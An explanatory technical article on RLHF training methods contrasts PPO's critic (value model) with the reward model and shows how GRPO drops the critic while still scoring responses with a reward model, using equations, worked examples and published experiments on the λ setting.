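# GRPO's removal of the critic network versus removal of the reward model

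## What the critic and the reward model each do in PPO

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's finished response, and training aims to raise that score. A critic is another network that predicts the score while the response is still incomplete, and its predictions serve only to make training less noisy.

The critic and the reward model are both part of the standard setup of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and much of the early work on chat models also used it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic, but still trained against a reward model. Dropping the critic and dropping the reward model are therefore separate decisions.

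### Training a language model by reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities by trial and error. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives the response a number, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens of high-reward responses more probable and those of low-reward responses less probable, and the cycle repeats. InstructGPT's run used about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 different prompts, in batches of 512, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The model being trained is called the policy, or sometimes the actor.

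*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. Suppose the policy sometimes lists the eight primes and adds them correctly, and sometimes counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. Training should make the correct response more common.

The update has the same shape in PPO and its relatives:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

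θ stands for the policy's weights, $s_t$ for the prompt plus everything written so far, and $a_t$ for the next token. Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes this token more probable. $\Psi_t$ measures how good the token was, and the update makes the token more probable if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The obvious choice for $\Psi_t$ is the reward itself. That works on average, but it is noisy. Say the correct response to the primes prompt gets a reward of 10 and the wrong one gets 8. Both numbers are positive, so the update pushes both responses up, and the correct one gains ground only because the push is a little harder and only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward one would have expected anyway. What remains is the advantage:

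$$\text{advantage} = \text{reward} - \text{baseline}$$

With a baseline of 9, the correct response has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1, so the update now moves their probabilities in opposite directions. Subtracting the baseline does not change the training objective, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated.

Telling whether a reward of 10, for example, is high or low requires a baseline, and a critic is one way of getting it. The simplest baselines, as Lambert notes, are averages of the rewards in a batch, which can be computed without training a network. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case for critics when it says that one is needed to tell a high reward from a low one.

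### How a reward model gets its scores

For many prompts nobody can write down a formula for a good response. People can, however, say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model turns such comparisons into a score. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs. OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt x and a complete response y and returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is:

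$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, turning the difference in scores into a probability that the labeler prefers $y_w$. If the response ending in 77 scores 2 and the one ending in 78 scores 0, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the score of the response ending in 77 relative to the other.

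This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score, or even a different constant for each prompt, would not change it. The reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI had to set it separately by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The arbitrary zero point is another reason to use a baseline, because a raw score of 10 on the primes prompt means very little until we know what other responses to that prompt tend to receive.

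A reward model also only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. For comparison, the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### One PPO step and its four models

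PPO usually keeps up to four models loaded at once (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, *Back to Basics*, 2024). *Efficient RLHF* (2023) and *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a family of open Chinese models, list the same four. Here is what each model does with the primes prompt.

**The policy** writes a response to each prompt. It typically starts as a copy of a model already trained on human-written demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning), and its weights change with every update.

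**The reward model** takes the prompt and the whole response and returns one number. Its training on comparisons ends before PPO starts, and in the standard setup its weights stay fixed during the run.

**The reference model** is a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning began. It writes nothing. It reads the response that the policy has just written and computes how probable each token would have been under the old weights. Where the policy now gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, the reward for that token goes down. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reward at token t then becomes:

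$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

T is the last token, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.02 for InstructGPT). The reward model's score is added only at T, so the reward for every earlier token is just the penalty.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, gives two reasons for penalising drift. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding, and it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. To show what happens when the penalty is too weak, the researchers trained a range of policies against the same reward model, optimising some much more strongly than others. With a little optimisation, labelers liked the summaries better. With more, they liked them less, and eventually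 the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

**The critic** also takes the prompt and response as input, but at every token it uses the text so far to predict the reward still to come. It learns from the rewards that the policy's responses receive, and its weights change throughout the run.

With all this in hand the step can finish. The rewards and the critic's predictions together give an advantage $A_t$ for each token, and the policy's weights move so as to increase:

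$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent snapshot, not the older reference model. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2, so once a token with a positive advantage is more than 20% likelier than before, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. Likewise, once a token with a negative advantage is more than 20% less likely, lowering its probability further doesn't help. This clipping keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. The critic has its own update.

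### The critic's loss and the advantage

The critic's training is ordinary regression. Write $V_\psi(s_t)$ for its prediction at token t and $G_t$ for the sum of the rewards that actually followed from there to the end. The loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_t \big(V_\psi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the KL penalty and let the reward be 1 for the response ending in 77 and 0 for the one ending in 78. The target $G_t$ is then 1 at every token of the correct response and 0 at every token of the wrong one. Right after the prompt, though, the two responses are still identical. The critic cannot output both 1 and 0 there, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average. If the policy currently gets half its attempts right, that is 0.5. Further along the two texts diverge, and so can the predictions. A reasonably good critic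 might produce figures like these, which are made up for illustration:

| Text so far | Response ending in 77 | Response ending in 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt and list of primes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prompt, list and additions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Finished (actual reward) | 1 | 0 |

The incorrect response's mistake was including 1 in its list, and the critic's prediction drops at exactly that point. The mistake can't be located from the reward alone, since the reward is one number for the entire text.

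Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is PPO's usual way of turning such predictions into advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l}) \,\big]$$

The discount factor γ is normally 1 for language models, which makes each bracket the reward at a step plus the change in the critic's prediction. If we treat the three parts of the response ending in 78 as single tokens, the brackets are −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1.

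The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later brackets count towards an earlier token's advantage. At λ = 0, each part's advantage is its own bracket alone, which is −0.3 for the faulty list. At λ = 1, all later brackets count in full and the predictions in between cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. This is "reward minus baseline" again, and for the list it is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. At λ = 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default for language models, the list's advantage is about −0.49.

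The parameter λ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the estimate depends heavily on the critic's predictions, so errors in them bias the policy's updates. At λ = 1 an inaccurate critic introduces no such bias, but the estimate is noisier. Schulman and colleagues found that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for simulated robots learning to walk and stand up.

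PPO may need to rely even less on the critic when training language models. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models based on Llama 7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward increased with λ and was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so there is less noise to remove than in robotics. In the experiments in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), however, methods without a critic were less stable than PPO.

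A critic for language is hard to train. Shao and colleagues observe that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it difficult for the critic to predict accurately at every token before it. The developers of *Baichuan 2* trained their critic for 20 steps before they started training the policy. The order of updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues compute advantages with the critic from before its latest update. If the critic had already fitted the new batch perfectly, every bracket in the formula would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

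### Why the two networks are easy to mix up

The reward model and the critic have nearly the same architecture. Each is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of token probabilities, and each takes a prompt and a response as input. For InstructGPT, both had 6 billion parameters, and the critic started as a copy of the reward model, according to an appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The critic in the earlier summarization work also started from the reward model.

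The critic and the reward model can even share a base model. To save memory, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) loaded a single base model and ran the policy, the critic and the reward model as small sets of additional weights and output layers on top of it. The names also add to the confusion. The critic is also called the "value model" or "value function", and the reward model is sometimes called the "preference model". In everyday English, a critic is someone who judges finished work, which is closer to what the reward model does.

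The shared starting point is a convenience, however, and not what makes a network a critic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports an experiment in which the critic started from the supervised model with a randomly initialised output layer. After some preliminary training of the critic, results were similar to those with a critic copied from the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that both networks can start from a plain pretrained model. The differences lie in what each network learns from, and when, and in what its output is for:

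| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Prompt and finished response | Prompt and response so far |
| Outputs | One score per response | One prediction per token |
| Learns from | Human comparisons, before the run | Rewards of the policy's own responses, during the run |
| Loss | Pairwise: preferred against rejected | Squared error against the rewards that followed |
| During the run | Frozen | Changes along with the policy |
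| Purpose | Defines the goal | Predicts how well the policy will attain it |

A critic learns to predict rewards, so it can't be trained without some source of them, whereas a reward model can score responses without a critic. *Does RLHF Scale?* lists the critic as an optional model in PPO that stabilises training, while the reward model supplies the feedback.

### Rewards from other sources

A source of reward need not be a reward model. The reward is whatever number training tries to increase, and for some prompts a short program can compute it. Such a program is a verifier. For the primes prompt, as Lambert describes, the policy puts its final answer in a marked box, a simple text search extracts it, and the program returns 1 if the answer equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the response against a set of tests. (Some papers also apply the word to trained networks that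 mark solutions as right or wrong. In the narrower sense, a verifier has no learned weights.)

A judge model is somewhere between the two. It is a general language model that receives grading instructions along with the response, and its verdict becomes the reward. Developers could ask it, for instance, whether the response makes clear why 1 is not a prime, which a text search cannot settle. They don't have to collect comparisons or train a network for this, though some do train models to be better judges. But the reward still comes from a neural network, which can make mistakes. Lambert writes that judge models tend to score below purpose-built reward models on reward model benchmarks.

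Changing the source of the rewards does not change the critic's job, which is to learn by regression to predict them. If the rewards come from a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and we ignore the KL penalty, the critic's prediction partway through a response to the primes prompt is an estimate of the probability that the response will end in 77.

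## Why changing the baseline leaves the goal unchanged and changing the reward does not

Removing the critic from PPO takes away one way of computing a baseline, but a baseline does not change the update averaged over all the responses the policy might write. The reward determines the direction of that average update.

### The baseline term averages to zero

Take one prompt x and treat a whole response y as a single choice. Training tries to increase the expected reward, which is the reward of every possible response weighted by the probability that the policy writes it:

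$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The gradient of J is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. If R does not depend on the policy's weights, only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so we need to turn this into an average over responses that the policy actually writes. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇ log π, and substituting it yields:

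$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates it by sampling responses and averaging the term in brackets. Now subtract a baseline b from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] - b\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

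We can move b outside the expectation because it is the same number whichever response the policy writes. The expectation it multiplies is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. (With the KL penalty included, R does depend on the weights, but the extra term is −β times this same average, so it is zero too.)

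The argument also works token by token, with the text so far in place of the prompt. In Schulman and colleagues' proof, the baseline at a token can be any function of what came before that token. It can therefore change between tokens, as a critic's prediction does, and it doesn't have to be accurate. A critic that predicted 100 at every token would leave the average update unchanged, although individual updates would be extremely noisy.

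The baseline can even use information that the policy never sees. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give a sufficient condition: once the text so far is known, the extra information must be independent of the next token. The correct answer to a maths problem meets this condition, and so do the rewards of other responses sampled separately for the same prompt. The response's own reward and its later tokens do not. (GRPO's group mean does include the response's own reward, but by itself this only shrinks the average update by a constant factor.)

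### An example with two responses

Suppose the policy can write only two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and each has a probability of 0.5. The policy computes these probabilities from two raw scores, called logits. Raising A's logit by a small amount raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(B) at the same rate. Each sampled response therefore contributes its advantage times +0.5 or −0.5 to the gradient on A's logit:

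| Reward of A | Reward of B | Baseline | Gradient from sampling A | Gradient from sampling B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Suppose a model is equally likely to produce response A, which has a reward of 1, and response B, which has a reward of 0. With a baseline of 0.5, either sample gives exactly the right gradient. With a baseline of 10, sampling A lowers its probability, but the average gradient over many samples is still right. Swapping the rewards reverses the sign of that average, so training favours B whatever the baseline.

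If A has probability p, the average gradient on its logit is:

$$p(1-p)\,(R_A - R_B)$$

The baseline does not appear in this formula, and the rewards matter only through their difference. Adding 5 to both rewards has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 5, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect the average update. Doubling both rewards doubles the average gradient but doesn't change its direction. A change to the reward can make training favour a different response only if it alters how responses to the same prompt compare with one another.

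If the "baseline" depends on which response the policy wrote, subtracting it in effect changes the reward. Suppose we subtract 2 when the response is A and nothing when it is B. The update then uses −1 and 0, so by the same formula the average gradient is −0.25 and training favours B.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a baseline reduces noise. The expected reward is the usual baseline, and Schulman and colleagues write that the resulting advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, but there are exceptions. If A has a probability of 0.9, the expected reward is also 0.9, and using it as the baseline gives a gradient variance of 0.0576, compared with 0.0009 without a baseline. The average gradient is 0.09 in both cases. With the baseline, the noise comes from the rare samples of B, which have a large negative advantage and change the logit a lot.

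### When the critic does more than set a baseline

PPO's critic is only a baseline if λ, the GAE setting, is 1. Suppose the only reward is R, at the end of the response, the discount factor is 1, and D tokens remain, counting the current one. The GAE formula then rearranges to:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{D-1} R \;-\; V(s_t)$$

The last term, $V(s_t)$, is a valid baseline because the critic makes this prediction before the policy draws the token. The predictions inside the sum come later and depend on the token that the update is evaluating, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Using them in place of part of the observed reward is called bootstrapping.

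Bootstrapping is harmless if the critic is exactly right, because its prediction after a token then equals the average reward that follows that token. Otherwise, the critic's errors bias the update. Suppose each response in the example has a second token that simply ends it, and the critic wrongly predicts 0.3 after A and 0.6 after B. At λ = 0, the average gradient on A's logit is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075. Training then makes A less common even though A has the higher reward, because the critic's predictions replace the reward in the update. At λ = 1, the average gradient is the correct 0.25, even with the same critic.

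At λ = 0.95 the average is still 0.23, because the reward is only one token away and keeps 95% of the weight. In a long response, though, the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. The final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 positions before the end, and less than $10^{-22}$ for a token 1,000 positions before the end.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a real run. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, and a verifier provided the reward. As was common practice, the critic started as a copy of a reward model and λ was 0.95. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

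The verifier checked only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to the critic. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic copied from it therefore makes predictions that rise along the response, whether or not the reasoning is good. GAE counts each rise as an advantage, and the rises add up most for the earliest tokens. In their account, this pushed the policy towards short responses.

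Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a poor solution, even with unlimited samples.

### Experiments on λ

Two widely cited experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggested that PPO for language models should not bootstrap. In the first, described above, Ahmadian and colleagues found that reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. They also tested a simplified PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. On the dialogue data with the Llama model, GPT-4 chose its responses over those in the dataset 52.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for ordinary PPO.

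The other experiment is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At λ = 1 it came close to GRPO. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem, since at λ = 1 the critic only supplies a baseline, and GRPO supplies one without a critic. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO, because PPO required tuning λ and keeping a critic in memory.

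*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern by training Qwen models with PPO and a verifier that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable.

Yuan and colleagues got a different result once they had repaired the critic. They first trained it on responses from a fixed policy, and throughout they used λ = 1 to compute the critic's own targets. They then varied λ only in the policy's update:

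| λ in the policy's update | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

Here λ = 1 was the worst of the four. Even at 0.95, when almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens directly, the model did far better than in the run that collapsed, probably because a well-trained critic passed the information on through its predictions. So 0.95 is not bad in itself, but it relies on a good critic.

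Venkatraman and colleagues also point out that Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek had compared λ = 1 only with values of 0.95 or lower, leaving the range between untested. For responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues chose λ ≈ 0.99989, which gives the final reward about 40% of its weight at the first token of a maximum-length response. This clearly beat λ = 1 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, though they ran each setting with only two random seeds.

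The best λ therefore depends on the length of the response. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested a rule from earlier work that sets it separately for each response of length L:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of response length. In a deliberately small test with 1,460 maths problems, the model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on held-out AIME problems later declined. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. Qi and colleagues found the best compromise with the length-dependent rule at α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token.

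Another way to keep the final reward from fading is to apply λ less often. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies it once per turn instead of once per token, so lowering it from 1 to 0.95 has only a slight effect on the first turn. The older experiments are still good evidence against using 0.95 per token by default on long responses, but they don't show that all bootstrapping hurts.

### Equal averages do not guarantee equal runs

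The theorem describes an average over unlimited samples from one fixed policy. A real run updates the policy after each limited batch and samples the next batch from the new policy, so noise in one step affects every later step.

Another experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter even when the average update stays the same. They compared an ordinary critic with one that received information hidden from the policy, such as the completed grid of a Sudoku. They kept λ at 1, so both critics served only as baselines and the extra information could help only by reducing noise. The better-informed critic led to higher rewards in all four comparisons. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a half-filled grid can still be completed.

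Larger batches also reduce noise, which makes the choice of baseline less important. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure how closely a batch's gradient points in the direction of the true one. Their approximation for the cosine of the angle between the two is:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

B is the number of responses in the batch and ν measures the noise. As B grows, the noise term disappears and the cosine approaches its upper limit, the constant c, which is 1 for an unbiased method and lower for one whose bias changes the gradient's direction.

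Wei and colleagues then ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and the results were consistent with this explanation. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat the version of PPO that bootstrapped heavily and matched those that bootstrapped lightly. In simulated control tasks, using no bootstrapping gave almost the same results as light bootstrapping.

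Wei and colleagues caution that an analysis of one fixed policy does not guarantee what happens over many updates. For example, on the primes prompt with rewards of 10 and 8, if there is no baseline, every response the policy samples becomes more likely. If the policy samples several wrong responses in a row, it will then sample the wrong one more often and may rarely sample the correct one. With a baseline of 9, sampling a wrong response makes it less likely.

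*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in simple problems with a single choice followed by a reward, the baseline can determine whether an algorithm converges. Differences in variance do not always explain this effect. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses the natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The variance of this method is unbounded with or without a baseline, but using the expected reward as the baseline helps because it makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the probability of the best choice from vanishing.

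PPO's clipping is another reason runs can differ. The baseline term cancels only if every sampled token contributes to the gradient, and clipping leaves out tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction of their advantage. The baseline determines which advantages are positive, so it also affects which tokens are left out.

This hardly mattered in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, where clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and turning it off did no harm. But Qi and colleagues saw PPO's training reward rise and then collapse on their 1,460 problems, even with λ = 1. They kept the reward and still used the critic as a baseline, but training was stable once they changed the clipping rule to limit the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.

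## How GRPO replaces the critic and where it calls a reward model

GRPO has no critic. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO still needs a source of rewards, and DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced the algorithm, used a reward model.

### The reasons for dropping the critic

Shao and colleagues give two reasons for removing the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token.

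GRPO avoids the difficulty of predicting reward at every token by using a single number for each prompt, the group's mean reward, to estimate the reward expected before the policy has written anything. A larger group gives a better estimate. If a verifier returns 1 or 0 and the policy solves a problem half the time, the mean of a group of 64 is typically off by about 0.06, and the mean of a group of 4 by about 0.25.

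Without a critic, GRPO has no information about where a response went wrong. If a response to the primes prompt lists 1 as a prime, every token in it gets the same negative advantage, including the tokens for the actual primes.

Shao and colleagues add that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. Subtracting the group mean also removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. This argument only makes sense if there is a reward model, because a verifier's scores of 0 and 1 have a fixed meaning and include no arbitrary constant.

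### One GRPO step

With G responses per prompt, one step goes as follows:

1. The current policy, which we call $\pi_{\text{old}}$ once the update begins, writes responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a prompt q.
2. The reward model scores each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

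$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Every token of response i receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$.
5. The policy's weights move so as to increase the objective:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

The reward model runs only in step 2. This is line 8 of Shao and colleagues' pseudocode, which computes the rewards by running the reward model $r_\varphi$. The pseudocode also lists reward models among its inputs, along with the initial policy and the prompts. It doesn't include a critic anywhere.

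The clipped part of the objective, including the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, is the same as in PPO. The number of tokens in response i is $L_i$, so the objective averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group. (Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops this division by length and the division by the standard deviation, because both can bias the update.)

The KL penalty has moved. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so it affects the critic's targets and the advantages. GRPO puts it directly in the objective as $D_{i,t}$, which keeps it out of the group's rewards. Shao and colleagues did this to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. Their formula for the penalty is:

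$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Both probabilities are for the token the policy wrote. D is 0 if they are equal and positive otherwise. For a token with a probability of 0.4 under the current policy and 0.2 under the reference model, D is about 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, D is about 0.31.

The average of D over tokens drawn from the current policy equals the KL divergence. The average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ over all tokens, which simplifies to the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and is therefore 1. This cancels the −1 at the end of the formula and leaves the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the definition of the divergence.

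Shao and colleagues also work out how much the penalty contributes to the update. If the policy makes only one update per batch, the gradient of each token's log-probability has the coefficient:

$$\hat{A}_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

DeepSeekMath sets β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to 0.04. If a token is twice as likely under the current policy as under the reference model, the penalty adds −0.02 to that token's gradient coefficient, while the advantage often adds around +1 or −1.

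### One group scored by a verifier and by a reward model

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the primes prompt. Two arrive at the correct answer of 77. One counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another counts both 1 and 9 and gets 87. The reward model's scores below are made up:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 77 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
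| Reward from a verifier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reward from a reward model | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Resulting advantage | +0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 | +0.94 |

The verifier's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.06. (These are population standard deviations. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would shrink all eight advantages by the same 13%.)

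The reward model gave the response with two mistakes a lower score than the response with one, so the update pushes harder against it. The verifier only checks the final answer and treats the two wrong responses alike. But the calculation is the same in both cases, and in code it might look like this:

```python
rewards = score(prompt, responses)   # a verifier or a reward model
advantages = (rewards - rewards.mean()) / (rewards.std() + 1e-8)
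```

The small constant prevents division by zero when all four rewards are equal, in which case every advantage is 0. The code after the first line does not depend on how `score` works. If the reward model mistakenly gave its highest score to the response ending in 87, the code would still run, and training would make that response more likely. Subtracting the group mean would not prevent this.

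Widely used software also lets users swap the reward source. The introductory example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular reinforcement learning library, trains a small Qwen model with GRPO and a function that checks answers. Hugging Face says users can choose such custom functions "instead of dense reward models". The GRPO trainer in Swift, another training library, takes reward models in the same list as reward functions, according to Swift's *Reward Model* page. Each entry has a weight, so a single run can combine a verifier with a reward model.

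### The original experiment

Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, they used about 144,000 questions related to the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the policy, each limited to 1,024 tokens. The batch size was 1,024, or 16 questions if that number counts responses.

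The first GRPO run updated the policy only once per batch. The current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ were therefore still the same model when the update was computed, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ was 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL penalty, the run was plain REINFORCE with group-normalised rewards.

Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on tests that the training questions did not target. On one of these, a set of Chinese elementary-school problems called CMATH, it went from 84.6% to 88.8%.

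The rewards came from a neural network that Shao and colleagues trained from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, the pretrained model from which the policy was also derived. They built its training data with the method of *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which labels the steps of a solution without human annotators. A language model writes several continuations from each step, and a program compares their final answers with the known correct answer. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025), which adapts the method, describes two kinds of label. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer, and the "soft" label estimates the probability of reaching it from that step. If three of eight continuations are correct, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

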